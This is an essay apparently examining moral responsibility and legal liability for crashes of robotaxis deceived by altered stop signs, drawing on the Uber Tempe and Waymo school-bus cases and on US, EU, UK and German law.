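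The possibility of deception especially weakens the proposal to ban human drivers. Sparrow and Howard foresaw that human drivers would cut in front of automated cars that always give way, and saw this as another reason to ban them. But a ban would not stop someone from attacking the cars with adversarial patches or a laser, since the attacker need not be driving. Sparrow and Howard also observe that all vehicles running the same software effectively have the same driver. If that driver turned out to be easy to deceive, a city that still allowed human driving could suspend its robotaxis and rely on human drivers, while a city that had banned human driving might have to choose between running vehicles it knew to be unsafe and having hardly any cars on the road.

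## Moral responsibility when no one was driving

When a human driver runs a stop sign and hits a cyclist, people can ask whether the driver was drunk or looking at a phone. The robotaxi at the altered stop sign had no driver, and no engineer chose what it did. The company delegated the driving and could have withdrawn the car, but that does not mean anyone there deserves blame for the injury. Some philosophers conclude that learned systems can injure people without anyone being to blame.

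### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. Nobody who makes or runs a learned system can predict or control its behaviour well enough to meet that condition.
3. Learned systems still cause harm for which someone seems to deserve blame.
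4. So some harms seem to call for blame that no person deserves.

With ordinary machines, the instructions determine who is responsible. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally has only themselves to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that learns has no complete set of instructions. Matthias imagines a robot pet that discovers it can save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a child. The parents only switched the robot on, and the manufacturer never programmed it to gallop.

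The first premise is plausible as long as it does not require too much foresight. Drunk drivers deserve blame because they knew that driving drunk was dangerous, even though they could not predict whom they would hit. Matthias gives little weight to such general knowledge. He says that statistics about how well most lifts perform are no guarantee against errors, and so do not help to decide who is responsible. But blame for carelessness does not require a guarantee. If a company knows that its cars miss one stop sign in 10,000, and the fleet passes 50,000 a day, it can expect about five misses a day. It can decide whether that risk is acceptable without knowing where the misses will happen.

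The second premise is most convincing for machines that keep learning after they are sold, like the robot pet. A robotaxi developer can instead finish training and testing the software before releasing the same version to every car. The engineers still cannot list everything it will do, but people decide whether to release it and where the cars run. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody could sufficiently predict its behaviour. They find it more controversial to blame the developers, who have less power over that decision.

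Blame can also be hard to assign when many people contribute to a harm. Suppose five teams each make a choice that raises the risk to cyclists by 20%. Together, these choices make the risk about 2.5 times as high, although no team made a large mistake. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies had this problem long before machine learning. Anyone whose job was to check the combined risk may be to blame for missing it. If nobody had that job, the blame may belong to whoever organised the work.

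The third premise is the weakest, because many harms do not call for blame. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. He says nobody is responsible then, and society bears the loss. Simpson and Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare learned systems to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs also doubt that there is a real gap.

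If everyone took reasonable care, nobody may be to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that it is still unclear what reasonable care means for learned systems. Simpson and Müller want the failure rate to be as low as technologically feasible, which could leave engineers to decide when engineers are at fault. This is a good reason for outsiders to set the standard, but it does not show that someone must be to blame for every crash. The standard also cannot rely on the good-faith assumption, so a developer that tested its cars only in ordinary traffic, and never against deliberate deception, has not taken reasonable care.

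### Sharing responsibility among people

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) argue in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* that the person using the car can be blamed for a crash only if they had a real chance to prevent it. They cite German figures of about one injury accident for every 1.46 million kilometres driven. At that rate, someone travelling day and night at 50 kilometres per hour would go more than three years between such accidents on average, and could hardly stay alert the whole time. If the state blamed that person for causing a death through inattention, the accusation would be false, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call this a form of defamation.

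They propose instead that users share the cost of crashes through a tax or mandatory insurance, perhaps based partly on distance. Everyone who uses these vehicles takes part in a practice that endangers others. The user whose car happens to crash did nothing the other users did not do, so making that one person pay for everything would be unfair.

Their proposal covers vehicles that nobody has tampered with. It seems to apply to the case of the altered stop sign, because the attacker tampered with the sign and not the car. The reasoning also fits, because passengers benefit from a service whose weaknesses expose cyclists to attack. But a shared fund settles only who pays, so the cyclist could be fully compensated and still not know whether someone had done wrong.

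Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that an automated car acts as a partner in a collaboration that humans start, supervise and manage, so there is much less reason to worry about responsibility gaps. For a robotaxi, those humans would include the people who send it out and update its software.

This usefully corrects the idea that the car itself is to blame. But the word "collaboration" suggests people who work together and know what the others are doing, whereas a perception engineer and a remote assistant may never have met. Being in charge is also not enough to make someone blameworthy. A restaurant manager supervises the cook, but may have done nothing wrong if a well-trained cook unexpectedly serves raw chicken.

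Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, each of which could arise at the altered stop sign.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | Nobody could reasonably have predicted that the patches would work |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | The engineers cannot tell the cyclist why the software misread the sign |
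| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A regulator approved the car using company tests that it could not examine |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Each team assumes that another team is working on deception |

The gaps in responsibility need different remedies. Software that is easier to explain would help the engineers answer the cyclist, but would not make anyone test the car against adversarial patches. Under new compensation rules, the cyclist might be paid for the injury, but the rules might not prevent the next one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing the whole organisation for meaningful human control, which would also make it easier to assign blame fairly. If a named person has the duty and the means to look for ways of deceiving the car, an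 investigator can ask whether that person did the job.

### The desire to punish

Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* discusses punishment rather than compensation. He argues that when people suffer harm, they look for a wrongdoer who deserves to be punished, and that as robots cause more harm, people will want to punish the robots and their makers. But a robot lacks the moral capacities that would make punishment appropriate, and in many cases its makers will not deserve punishment either. He calls this mismatch a retribution gap.

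Danaher argues that people deserve punishment only if they intended the harm, were recklessly indifferent to it or were grossly negligent. Ordinary negligence is not enough, so an engineer who makes an ordinary mistake might deserve criticism, and the company might owe compensation, without anyone deserving punishment.

Danaher accepts that, for someone who believes in retribution, nothing is missing if nobody deserves punishment. But he worries that people may punish a scapegoat, or lose trust in the courts and take revenge themselves. He considers making senior managers answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. As a warning, he cites the 1946 case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for his soldiers' war crimes although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. It is fairer to blame a manager who accepted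 responsibility for the robots in advance than it was to blame Yamashita, but only if the manager had some way to discover the problem.

Experiments suggest that people blame machines, though not always for good reasons. Danaher describes a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. In an earlier study by Hinds and colleagues, people held robots less responsible when the robots looked less human. Danaher objects that a robot's looks and explanations should not affect how much blame it gets. He also warns that a manufacturer could exploit these biases to shift blame from itself to its product. These results don't clearly predict how people would judge a robotaxi, which has a great deal of autonomy but looks nothing like a person.

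Neither experiment included a hacker. Danaher also cites research by Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people tend to punish in proportion to how serious the wrong is and how blameworthy the person is. If that holds here, people would direct most of their anger at an attacker who meant to injure someone. It is unclear how angry they would also be at a company that had ignored the weakness.

*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) questions whether people's retributive intuitions deserve any authority. A debunking argument casts doubt on an intuition by explaining where it comes from. Even if the argument succeeds, people may still want to punish someone. The paper gives the example of people near Phoenix who threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation, after another company's test car, an Uber, killed a pedestrian in 2018. But that crash left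 no responsibility gap, because several people could fairly be blamed for it.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An automated system was driving the car, and Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed.

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time the label changed, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions. It also could not predict that a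 pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait a second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false or the human driver took over. After that second, it still did not brake fully, because Uber had decided against full braking merely to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

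Vasquez was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. A television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. Her lawyers said she was looking at work messages on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to prevent the crash. Vasquez pleaded guilty in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber.

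The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers as contributing factors, along with weak state oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The NTSB does not assign fault, so these findings do not rank the parties by blame. The last person able to prevent a crash may not be the person most to blame for it.

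Matthias's second premise fails in this case because unpredictable learning had little to do with the most serious errors. People at Uber decided to delay the braking and disable Volvo's system. They also had good reason to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, since Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and the company trained its drivers to watch for people crossing there illegally.

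Vasquez's inattention was foreseeable too. The NTSB reports that research consistently shows people are very bad at watching for failures in automation, and get worse as the automation becomes more reliable. About five months before the crash, Uber went from two people in each car to one. Supervisors rarely looked at the video from inside the cars, although between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who broke the rule against using phones.

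Vasquez had the real chance to intervene that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin require, so it was fair to blame her. Danaher's fear of scapegoating applies only in part, because a scapegoat is innocent and she was not. But it was unfair to punish only her, because others had given her a job that people do badly and then hardly checked how she was doing it. It is harder to say which individuals at Uber deserved punishment. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Whoever arranged the work that way shares the blame, but the NTSB did not investigate whether anyone was reckless or grossly negligent.

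### The school bus in Austin

In Tempe, a person was supposed to catch the software's mistakes. In the Austin school-bus case, the Waymo correctly stopped, but a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to a prompt about the bus, so the car started moving again.

School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) blames the assistant in its headline, but the NTSB's document describes its information as preliminary and says that investigators have yet to determine the probable cause. The document also omits most of what one would need to judge the assistant, such as how clear the picture was, how long they had to answer, and what training Waymo had given them.

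Four other vehicles passed the bus before the remote assistant replied, and a fifth followed the Waymo past it. No assistant misled those drivers, so they are easier to blame than anyone at Waymo. Their conduct does not excuse Waymo, but it shows how ordinary the offence was.

Waymo had plenty of warning about school buses. Texas officials cited in The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) said its cars had illegally passed them at least 19 times since the start of the school year. In December 2025, the company announced a software recall covering the generation of driving system used by the car in the January incident. The NTSB is also investigating an incident two days after the January one, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one more on 25 March.

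Given this history, a careful company would have asked what should happen if a car stops for a school bus and an assistant says there isn't one. It could have required a second opinion, or kept the car waiting until the stop arms folded in. Whoever decided that a single "No" was enough may be more to blame than the person who typed it. However, the NTSB has not explained the earlier incidents, which may have had other causes.

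Nyholm's view fits this case well, because a human and a machine made the decision together. The case also shows that finding the human in the collaboration isn't enough to assign blame, since the most visible person may have had very little authority. For now, nobody outside the investigation knows how to divide the blame. But a responsibility gap exists only if nobody is to blame, not if we don't yet know who is.

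### When somebody altered the sign

The altered stop sign may seem simpler, because someone deliberately made the car fail. If the attacker meant to injure somebody, they had the knowledge and control that blame requires, and they meet Danaher's standard for punishment. Matthias observed that a programmer gives up some control over a learned system to the environment it operates in. He was thinking of machines that learn from their surroundings, but an attacker who changes those surroundings can take some of that control.

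The attacker's guilt does not clear everyone else, because one party's blame does not reduce another's. If a hospital ignores warnings about an unlocked drug cupboard and a thief uses the drugs to poison a patient, the hospital is at fault, and the thief is no less guilty. Similarly, how much the developer is to blame depends on what it knew about the weakness the attacker exploited and what it could have done about it.

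Suppose the company's testers find that certain patches hide stop signs from the car's cameras, and that 12 junctions in the city are missing from its map. Adding the junctions would take a week, and avoiding them until then would make a few trips slightly longer. A manager who hears this and does nothing is accepting a serious risk to other people to avoid a small inconvenience. That is reckless, and the manager could deserve punishment as well as the attacker. Even Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, who want to limit manufacturers' liability so that automated vehicles can develop, make an exception for cases like the Ford Pinto, a car whose makers knew it had major safety defects but thought them too expensive to fix.

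If the manager had heard only that researchers had deceived other cars, and had ordered thorough tests that found nothing, they would deserve no blame. But a manager who avoided testing so as not to find a weakness would have a poor excuse, because they chose not to know. Accepting that excuse would reward companies for not testing.

The police may never find the attacker. This would not create a responsibility gap, because the attacker still deserves the blame, but it could leave the cyclist with the same frustration Danaher describes. People might then blame the company simply because it is the only party they can identify. The company should answer for what it knew and did, but the attacker's escape does not make it more guilty.

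A crash is harder to judge when an attack leaves no trace in the logs, because the record then looks like that of an ordinary fault. Suppose that of every 100 such records, 95 come from ordinary faults and five from attacks. Anyone who assumed a fault every time would usually be right, but that would not justify publicly blaming the developer for one particular crash. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's warning about false accusations applies to companies and engineers as well as to users. But the developer should not be able to excuse itself merely by suggesting an attack. If it failed to keep camera images that could have shown whether there was an attack, it is to blame for that failure, whatever caused the crash.

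The person who placed the patches might not have wanted to hurt anyone. Suppose a prankster wanted a video of a robotaxi running a stop sign and assumed that the car would brake for anybody in its way. The prankster still knew what stop signs are for and risked other people's safety to get the video. They deserve less blame than someone who wanted to hurt the cyclist, but still a good deal.

If a second prankster does the same thing at the next junction and no cyclist happens to be there, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's reasoning implies that both pranksters deserve the same blame, although only the first has an injured person to apologise to. Many people would blame the second much less. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider a driver who goes too fast and kills a child who runs into the road. They reject the view that luck makes no moral difference to a driver who is entirely without fault but an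 enormous difference to one who is even slightly careless. They argue that no driver is entirely without fault, because everyone who drives knowingly puts others at risk.

The case closest to a real responsibility gap would involve an even more innocent culprit. A student might copy a pattern from a poster onto a stop sign, leaving the word "STOP" clearly readable, with no idea that the pattern affects cameras. The student is to blame for defacing the sign, but hardly for the cyclist's injury. If the developer had tested its cars carefully and had no reason to suspect such a pattern, it would not be to blame either. The crash would be much like one caused by leaves covering the sign. The cyclist would still be owed an explanation and help with the costs of the injury, but nobody would deserve to be punished for the crash.

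## Legal liability when a vehicle has been deceived

The cyclist hit at the altered stop sign needs money for treatment and lost wages, whether or not anyone deserves blame. The attacker owes that money, but the police may never find the attacker, or the attacker may be unable to pay for a serious injury. The cyclist therefore needs to know whether a company or an insurer must pay for a crash that somebody else set up.

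### Negligence, defects and other people's crimes

To win a negligence claim, the cyclist has to show that a company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. American judges sometimes treat reasonable care as a comparison of costs. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

B < PL,

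where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose adding some missing stop signs to the robotaxi's map costs $50,000, and an injury at one of those junctions costs $2 million. If the chance that an attack there injures someone is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $20,000, and the company is not negligent under the formula. If somebody then publishes a working attack pattern and the chance rises to 1 in 10, the expected loss is $200,000, and the company is negligent if it leaves the map as it is.

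Product liability depends on whether the product was safe, not on how carefully the company behaved. A product can be defective because it departs from its intended design, has an unsafe design or comes with inadequate warnings. Every robotaxi with the same software might misread the altered sign, so the cyclist would allege an unsafe design.

American courts use two main tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test favors the cyclist, because people expect a car to stop at a stop sign they can read themselves. Under the second, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the danger at an acceptable cost. The cyclist might then need an expert to show that giving the map more weight than the camera would have prevented the crash without making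 the car more dangerous in other situations.

The company's failing must also have caused the injury, and here the attacker's crime comes between the two. Lawyers call such an event an intervening cause. It frees the company from liability only if a court decides that it supersedes the company's own failing, which depends largely on whether the company could have foreseen it. For example, if a hotel ignores a broken lock after several break-ins and the next intruder injures a guest, the guest may be able to sue the hotel, because a working lock is meant to prevent such crimes.

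Victims do not always win when they sue a company for failing to prevent someone else's attack. In *Gimenez v. McLane Foodservice*, a woman's former partner unlawfully entered her workplace and set her on fire. She argued that poor security had made the attack foreseeable. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Florida law and found that her employer was not a proximate cause of her injuries, meaning a cause close enough to make it liable. A developer of autonomous vehicles could cite this decision, but the comparison is imperfect, since setting someone on fire is dangerous anywhere, while patches on a sign that people can still read are dangerous mainly because of a weakness in the car.

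### What the company knew

In *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles*, a study for RAND, Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues (2019) imagined several attacks, including one in which hackers manipulate traffic lights to cause collisions. They concluded that existing American civil law could probably handle small and medium-sized attacks, and that manufacturers, software companies and distributors might all be liable for a hack carried out by someone else.

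They expected liability to depend heavily on whether anyone had already exploited the weakness and whether the company knew. This fits the Hand formula, because a known attack raises the probability of another. Their view leaves open how closely the earlier attack must resemble the new one. If developers were liable only when they knew of the exact arrangement of patches, they would nearly always escape liability for the first attack that used a new arrangement. If general awareness of adversarial attacks were enough, every developer since 2017 would count as having known, including those that tested their cars thoroughly and found nothing. A court could reasonably ask instead whether the developer's own tests, or published attacks on similar software, had revealed a weakness of the same kind.

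Winkelman and colleagues add that owners may be liable if they reject an important security update and a hacker then takes control of the car. This matters most for privately owned vehicles, since a robotaxi company usually installs its own updates.

A city may be liable too. Winkelman and colleagues expect immunity to protect many state and local government decisions about adapting roads to automated vehicles, but perhaps not routine work such as maintenance. If a resident reported strange patches on the stop sign and the road department left them for a month, the cyclist might have a claim against the city. Immunity rules vary greatly between states.

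### Whether altering a sign is computer intrusion

Prosecutors could charge the attacker with vandalism or assault without treating the patches as a hack. But whether the patches count as hacking still matters, because American anti-hacking law carries heavy penalties, allows some victims to sue, and affects what regulators expect of companies. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) examined whether the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, covers adversarial attacks. Some of these researchers had worked on the 2017 sticker experiments.

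One of their hypothetical cases closely resembles the altered stop sign. An engineer tells the founder of a driverless-car company how to deface a stop sign so that a car speeds up. The founder suspends his own fleet and defaces signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a sign and collides with another vehicle, injuring someone.

The Act punishes a person who knowingly transmits information or a command and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. A prosecutor could argue that the founder transmitted false information to the car through the sign. Courts have read the Act broadly when public safety was at stake. In *United States v. Mitra*, the court applied it to a man who jammed a police and emergency dispatch system with a radio signal.

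The founder could reply that he did not bypass any security barrier, and that the car's camera is there to read signs. In *United States v. Kane*, a man won money from an electronic poker machine by pressing its buttons in an order that triggered a flaw, and the court declined to treat this as hacking. Calo and colleagues think the arguments on each side may be equally strong.

They worry that a broad reading of the Act would cover too much. A shoplifter who deceives a facial-recognition camera with makeup, for example, has also sent false information to a computer. The Act punishes attempts too, so it is unclear whether someone who defaces a single sign has attempted to attack every car that passes, even those with human drivers. Researchers who test real cars might also break the law, because the Act makes no exception for them. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge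 good-faith security research, but this does not stop a company from suing.

The Supreme Court read another part of the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). That case concerned unauthorized access, not damage, so it does not settle the question, but it makes a very broad reading less likely.

If deceiving a car does not count as hacking, a company might claim that its duty to secure its computers does not include making its cars resist deceptive patches on signs. Calo and colleagues think failing to anticipate such tricks is as irresponsible as poor security in general. They suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, could treat weak resistance to known attacks as an unfair practice without deciding that a trick is a hack. It is right to separate these questions, because whether the attacker broke into a computer has little to do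 with how safe the cyclist could expect the car to be.

### United States

The cyclist would normally sue under state law, because Congress has not written liability rules for automated vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would set national safety standards and override state laws on automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The legislation tracker Bill Sponsor records that a House subcommittee forwarded the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. It was still pending in June, when Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) noted that the full committee had approved other vehicle legislation without major provisions on automation. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

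Even a federal law on automated driving might leave liability to the courts. A House bill on driverless trucks would give the manufacturer of a Level 4 truck the duties of a human driver during the trip. But FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* notes that the bill would not change the rules on product liability, shared fault and proximate cause. A manufacturer could therefore have a driver's duty to stop at the sign and still argue that the attacker caused the crash.

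American courts have heard claims about hackable cars, but apparently none from anyone injured by a deceived robotaxi. After researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet in 2015, owners sued the manufacturer for selling them vulnerable vehicles. In *Flynn v. FCA US* (2022), a federal appeals court rejected the case because the owners had not shown any loss. Another federal appeals court had rejected a similar claim in *Cahen v. Toyota* (2017). Someone injured by such a vehicle could show a loss, but neither decision helps establish when a weakness counts as a defect.

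The most relevant recent verdict, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, involves a careless driver rather than an attacker. In April 2019, George McGee was driving in Key Largo, Florida, using Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, when he bent down to look for his phone. His car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and crashed, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

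Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom allowed most of the case to go to trial, finding enough evidence for a jury to decide that defects in Autopilot were a "substantial factor" in the injuries. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that Bloom held McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

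Her order also explains that in Florida, compliance with industry standards is evidence that a product is not defective, but does not settle the matter (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). The plaintiffs' expert, Missy Cummings, did not have to specify a better design. She could testify that Autopilot performed less safely than a reasonable consumer would have expected, because it detected a stop sign about 61 metres ahead, as well as a pedestrian, but neither warned McGee nor braked.

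The robotaxi in the hypothetical case never detected its stop sign, so the cyclist could not argue that it failed to respond to a danger it had correctly identified. But the cyclist could use the same consumer-expectations test, at least in states that accept it, and a developer could not defend itself simply by showing that its competitors' cars were just as easy to deceive.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks this down into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

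In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. Tesla argued in November that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not any defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs answer that Tesla had misled McGee about the safety of Autopilot. If the appeals court accepted Tesla's argument, companies in later cases would find it easier to blame an attacker.

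A developer could also have a stronger defence against a claim involving an attacker than one involving a careless driver like McGee. The jury heard that Tesla's marketing had encouraged drivers to rely too much on Autopilot, so the company arguably contributed to McGee's carelessness, but developers don't encourage people to put patches on stop signs. The cyclist would have to connect the developer to the attack by arguing that it worked only because the car was easy to deceive.

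Even if the cyclist won, the division of fault could matter as much as the verdict. Tesla must pay $42.6 million in compensation, which is 33% of total losses of about $129 million, because Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share. Suppose the cyclist lost $1 million, and a jury found the attacker 70% responsible and the developer 30%. If each paid only its own share, the developer would owe $300,000, and the cyclist would probably never collect the rest. Under joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any liable party, the developer would owe the full $1 million and could try to recover $700,000 from the attacker.

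States differ in how they treat deliberate wrongdoers. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case about a shooting in a shop's car park, Florida's Supreme Court held that a negligent business cannot reduce its share of liability by blaming the person who intentionally committed the crime it should have guarded against. On that reasoning, a negligent developer in Florida might owe the cyclist more if an attacker caused the misreading than if a careless motorist contributed to the crash.

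A robotaxi company that builds a driving system, keeps the cars and sells only rides might also argue in its defence that it never supplied a product to anyone. Strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, developed for businesses that sell or distribute products. The cyclist could still claim negligence, but would then need evidence about the company's conduct as well as its car.

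### European Union

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) avoids that dispute. It counts software as a product and treats a company that makes a product for its own use as a manufacturer, so it covers a developer that runs its own robotaxis.

The directive applies to products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, continues to cover older ones. According to the introductory text published by the Council of the European Union, however, a product counts as newly put into service if an update or continued learning substantially modifies it. A robotaxi that entered service in 2025 might therefore come under the new rules if an update in 2027 substantially modifies it.

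A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, a court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's ability to keep learning and cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. The Council of the European Union adds that a cybersecurity vulnerability can itself make a product defective, and that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

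The directive does not define a cybersecurity vulnerability, so a manufacturer might argue that the term covers break-ins but not patches on signs. Even if that argument succeeded, the cyclist could still rely on the general test of expected safety. It is harder to say how much resistance to deception the public is entitled to expect. A car that missed any sign with a sticker on it would surely be defective. It is much less clear whether a car would be defective if it resisted every known attack and failed only against a pattern that took a skilled team a year to develop.

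If the car is defective, the attacker's involvement does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the cyclist. Article 13 applies this rule whenever a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, and the Council gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. In the earlier example, the cyclist could collect the full $1 million loss from the manufacturer, although the cyclist's own carelessness may still reduce the amount.

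The manufacturer has two other possible defences. It can argue that the defect arose after the car entered service, but Article 11 blocks this defence if the defect lies in software the manufacturer controls or in its failure to supply an update needed to keep the car safe. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the manufacturer knew, and researchers have published attacks on sign recognition since 2017. The defence might cover a new type of attack, although member states may remove it for certain products.

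The cyclist must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 10 makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after the cyclist has presented a plausible claim, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. Driving through a city is foreseeable use, and failing to stop at a legible stop sign looks like an obvious malfunction, although a manufacturer would argue that it isn't one when the sign has been sabotaged.

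A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the cyclist shows that they are likely. The Council of the European Union gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and adds that a claimant can benefit from the presumption without explaining how the AI system works. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

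The directive covers injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not damage to property used only for work. A courier hit while riding a bicycle used only for deliveries could therefore claim for a broken leg under the directive, but might need another legal basis to claim for the bicycle.

### United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the cyclist could claim compensation from the vehicle's insurer without suing the developer. Under section 2 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone who suffers damage. The scheme covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves safely.

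The cyclist has to show that the vehicle caused the accident, but not that it had a defect or that anyone was careless. Under section 8, causing an accident includes partly causing it, so the insurer could not avoid liability by arguing that the attacker was also a cause. An insurer might claim that a deliberate attack is not an "accident", a word the Act does not fully define. But the crash was accidental from the cyclist's point of view, and the scheme would fail many of the people it was meant to protect if compensation depended on the attacker's motive.

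An insurer also cannot add a general exclusion for hacking to its policy. The Act permits exclusions only in limited circumstances, such as when insured people are hurt after making forbidden changes to the software or failing to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer still compensates an injured outsider, but can sometimes recover the money from the insured person at fault. This resembles what Winkelman and colleagues expected of owners who refuse updates, but it keeps the cyclist out of the dispute.

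After paying, the insurer can claim against anyone else who was liable to the cyclist, including the developer or the attacker. It can usually afford experts and years of litigation more easily than the cyclist can. It also insures many vehicles, so it has a reason to find out whether others have the same weakness.

In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission treated interference mainly as a matter for criminal law. They recommended a more serious offence for people who cause death or serious injury by wrongfully interfering with a vehicle, road or traffic sign.

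In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 already makes it a crime to interfere with traffic equipment when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. A court must also consider what the accused knew, so someone who knew that patches on a sign would deceive a robotaxi could be guilty even though a passer-by might think the patches harmless. The court would not need to decide whether a sign can transmit information to a computer.

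### Germany

Section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a vehicle liable for injuries that arise from its operation, even without carelessness or a defect. The keeper is whoever uses the vehicle on their own account and controls its use, which for a robotaxi would normally be the fleet operator. The cyclist can claim directly from the keeper's compulsory insurer. The European directive leaves such national rules in place, so the cyclist could also make a product claim against the manufacturer.

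The keeper escapes liability if force majeure caused the accident. German courts limit this to events that come from outside the vehicle's operation, are so exceptional that nobody has to expect them, and cannot be prevented even with the greatest reasonable care. An attacker's patches come from outside, and a deliberate crime can sometimes qualify. A keeper could also argue that it couldn't have known about this particular sign.

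The cyclist has the better argument, though. Researchers have warned about altered signs for years, so an attack on one is now at least partly foreseeable, and a better map might have made it harmless. Parliament also narrowed the defence in 2002, when it replaced an exemption for unavoidable events with the present one for force majeure. Since then, a keeper has had to show more than that even an ideal driver could not have avoided the crash. No German court seems to have decided a case about a deceived automated vehicle, so some doubt remains, especially about attacks of a type nobody had anticipated.

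Someone who uses a vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent is liable instead of the keeper, unless the keeper's fault made the use possible. This rule covers a thief and might cover a hacker who steers the car remotely. It does not cover someone who changes a sign, because the company is still using the car to carry its passenger.

German law also limits what a keeper owes without fault. When an autonomous driving function causes an accident, the limit for deaths and injuries is €10 million in total, twice the ordinary amount. That is enough to compensate one cyclist, but it might not cover everyone hurt if a robotaxi drove into a crowd.

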